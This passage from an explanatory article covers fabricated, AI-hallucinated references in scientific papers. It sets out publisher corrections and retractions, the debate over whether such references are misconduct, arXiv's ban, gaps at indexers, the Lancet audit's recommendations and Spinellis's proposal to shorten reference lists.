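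Publishers can act when someone points out a specific case. The dental journal corrected its reference about two months after Cabanac's report, and Springer Nature retracted the bowel-surgery article. According to Tay, Springer Nature also retracted a machine-learning book because it could not verify 25 of the 46 references and no longer had confidence in the book's reliability.

Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, former editors of two leading American medical journals, want journals to retract every paper with a hallucinated reference. In a commentary published with the audit, they argue that authors are responsible for their entire paper and that retractions would make others check more carefully. Topaz disagrees, and told Retraction Watch that retraction is right when the false references are central to the conclusions, as they may be when 18 of 30 references are fabricated. He considers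 a correction more proportionate for one or two incidental references.

These positions would lead to very different numbers of retractions. According to Practical Neurology, only 246 of the 2,810 papers had three or more fabricated references. Bauchner and Rivara would also retract the other 2,564, while Topaz would probably correct most of them. But the number of fabricated references is only a rough guide to their importance, since a single one can support a paper's main claim.

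Cabanac thinks a paper with hallucinated references does not belong in the literature and compares it to a plane with missing bolts. He wants publishers to issue an expression of concern promptly and then decide whether to correct or retract the paper. Mohammad Hosseini, the research-ethics scholar, says a public correction is necessary even if the findings are unaffected and the authors disclosed their use of AI. Chris Graf, research-integrity director at Springer Nature, says the publisher corrects papers when authors can document how the error arose (for instance, from using a translation tool) and show that the rest of the paper is reliable. He says false references more often point to broader problems.

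Cabanac's sequence seems the most practical. An expression of concern warns readers at once and gives the journal time to check whether the rest of the paper is sound. Automatic retraction would be simpler and might deter more authors, but it would also withdraw clinical data provided by patients over a faulty reference in the introduction. Retractions would also depend too heavily on the distinction between fabricated references and garbled real ones, on which careful auditors disagree.

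### Whether it is misconduct

In a March 2026 paper that Naddaf and Quill describe, Hosseini and the bioethicist David Resnik proposed that references to nonexistent works count as fabricated data, a form of research misconduct, if they serve as data and directly support the paper's conclusions. References usually give background or credit earlier work, but in a review or a study of citation patterns, the cited works can themselves be the data. For example, a finding that nine of twelve trials showed a benefit depends on all twelve trials.

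The test works best for systematic reviews, which list the studies they include. It is harder to apply to narrative reviews, where some references support the argument and others have little bearing on it. The test also requires someone to read the paper, so an automated audit cannot apply it. Hosseini called the *Lancet* audit "simplistic" partly because it did not separate references that serve as data from less important ones. He considers inaccurate, biased or incomplete AI-generated references a bigger problem than wholly invented ones.

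A reference's role in a paper does not show what the author intended. Renee Hoch, head of publication ethics at PLOS, told Retraction Watch that the definition of research misconduct includes intent and that institutions, not journals, decide whether a case meets it. Topaz thinks many of the references in his audit resulted from honest mistakes by authors who did not verify an AI tool's output. Several commenters on the article disagreed. One argued that failing to confirm that a source exists borders on recklessness, and another that a fabricated reference proves the author never read the source.

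Dietterich defends the ban by arguing that authors who did not check something as simple as a reference may not have checked other things either. Some evidence supports this. arXiv's moderators rejected submissions with fabricated references more often than other submissions, even though they were not looking for such references, presumably because of other faults. But an association across thousands of papers does not show that any particular paper is unreliable, so it does not justify his stronger claim that arXiv "can't trust anything" in such a paper.

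Times Higher Education reports that some scholars consider a one-year ban too harsh for a first offence. Futurism's *Check Your Work* (2026) describes a vocal minority of academics who go further and want to write papers with AI without facing any penalty for its hallucinations. That would leave nobody responsible for the paper. The objection to a severe first penalty is more convincing, because Topaz nearly published a false reference even though he had checked his sources. A false reference shows that nobody properly checked the final list, but not whether the author had checked the sources earlier, as Topaz had, or checked nothing.

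A false reference can be corrected whatever the author intended, but a ban requires establishing intent, particularly if it also applies to co-authors who had no part in preparing the references.

### Indexers

Indexers have been much less prominent than publishers and preprint servers. Neither Retraction Watch's report on the audit nor Naddaf and Quill's feature mentions any measure against fabricated references by PubMed, Crossref, Scopus, OpenAlex, Semantic Scholar, Google Scholar or Clarivate, which owns Web of Science. This is weak evidence that the indexers have done nothing, because the reporters mostly questioned publishers and conferences. Retraction Watch contacted Elsevier, which owns Scopus, but received no answer in the short time before the audit appeared.

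Databases protect against fabricated citations only through practices they already had. Most drop unmatched references or keep them out of normal results. Google Scholar has the most to change because it may list an invented work among its results. None of these practices warns readers that a paper's reference list contains fabrications.

Crossref makes reference lists public, so outsiders can check them. Michał Wójcik, a neuroscientist, uses software to look for mismatched details in references from Crossref, and has reported more than 500 papers on PubPeer after checking the results by hand. A reader who commented on Retraction Watch's article searched reference lists for entries that named both "Doe J" and "Smith J" as authors, and found more than 300 suspicious articles. One was a 2025 paper in *Applied Materials Today* with at least nine apparently hallucinated references, all with dead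 DOIs. The paper is behind a paywall and not in PubMed, so the *Lancet* audit could not have included it, but anyone can read its reference list through Crossref.

Indexers also need to keep fake papers out. Tay warns that once Semantic Scholar or OpenAlex takes in an invented work, academic search tools will accept it as an ordinary record.

### The *Lancet* team's recommendations

Topaz and colleagues end their audit with four recommendations:

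1. Publishers should check references automatically before peer review.
2. Indexing services should add integrity metadata to article records, so that a warning about a paper's references appears wherever the record does.
3. Publishers should screen the papers they have already published, and correct or retract them when fabricated references compromise the conclusions.
4. Research-integrity databases should treat fabricated references as a separate category.

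Topaz told Lin that the first is the most urgent, and that the technology is ready but cost and established workflows are obstacles. This is somewhat optimistic, because the cost of the technology includes the staff time needed to confirm flags. At five minutes each, checking the 9,000 flags at ICLR would take 750 hours. That is manageable when many people share the work, but a small journal would need a tool with fewer false alarms. Publishers could reduce the load by returning flagged references to the authors and asking for a link to each source. Authors can also check their own lists first. One tool for this is bibCheck, developed by Cabanac and the French research agency CNRS and free for the agency's scientists.

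Integrity metadata would help readers most. Topaz told Lin that the affected papers remain in public databases without any warning and that other papers still cite them. According to a reader's comment on Retraction Watch, Topaz's own letter cites one of them as an example, which gave that paper its first citation. Databases count that citation like any other. Adding warnings, however, would require someone to decide when a paper deserves one and to hear appeals. Warnings based on unconfirmed flags would damage the reputations of authors who cite obscure but genuine works.

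Topaz considers the third recommendation the hardest. Checking millions of old papers is expensive, no organisation is responsible for it, and journals have little incentive to re-examine what they have published. They could start with the 2,810 papers his team has already identified, and then check review articles, because clinical guidelines may depend on them.

A separate category for fabricated citations in integrity databases would be easy to add and would make it possible to count how often publishers act, but at first it would do little else. A database that records only corrections and retractions will leave out the 98.4% of affected papers that have neither.

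| Measure | Effect on new papers | Effect on papers already published |
|---|---|---|
| Screening submissions (IOP Publishing, Frontiers, ICLR) | Removes some fabrications, though authors may submit elsewhere | None |
| Checking accepted papers (ACL) | Catches some that reviewers missed | None |
| arXiv's ban | May deter authors | Small, since readers can report a public paper |
| Correction and retraction | May deter authors | Repairs or withdraws papers, but rarely so far |
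| Integrity metadata (proposed) | Warns authors before they cite an affected paper | Marks papers with known problems |
| Screening published papers (proposed) | None | Finds cases that nobody has reported |

### Spinellis's proposal

In *A controversial proposal for hallucinated references*, the software engineering researcher Diomidis Spinellis (2026) proposes changing how authors produce references. He first proposes a technical measure, in which each paper would contain machine-readable data for its references, copied from the agencies that register DOIs, and each entry in the PDF would carry its DOI. A publisher's software could then compare the data with the agency's records. It would also compare the visible text of each reference with the data, in case a model had fetched a correct record and then written something else. References without a DOI would still need a manual check, but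 the publisher would know in advance how many there were.

This would remove one of the main sources of false alarms. In Stringhini and Blackburn's test of Hallucinator, almost half of the false alarms came from errors in extracting references from PDFs, a step that software would no longer need. It would also expose a fabricated reference that carries the DOI of an unrelated paper. It would help less in fields where many sources have no DOI. About 39% of the references in Crossref lack one, but some of these cite works whose DOI the author or publisher left out, so requiring it would lower the figure.

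Spinellis doubts that this is worth doing, because it would only make superficial reference lists more accurate. The second part of the proposal is to stop requiring long lists. Spinellis argues that they once showed that an author knew the literature, but no longer do now that anyone can get a plausible list from a chatbot. Papers would cite only what they need for attribution, evidence and establishing novelty. Spinellis points out that Einstein's 1905 paper on special relativity has no references. In place of a long section on related work, authors would archive an AI-assisted literature search, including the queries, the papers it found and the analysis.

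Shorter reference lists would probably contain fewer fabrications. If Topaz is right that many false references are incidental to the findings, they are the kind authors would drop first. Each remaining reference would also matter more to the argument, so authors and reviewers would have more reason to open it.

The archived search is less convincing. Many reviewers only skim reference lists, so they are unlikely to examine a log of queries and several hundred results. Models also tend to suggest famous papers, so a search that relies on them could miss obscure work that a careful author would have cited. And the proposal does little for review articles, which have to cover the literature and cannot do so with a short list.
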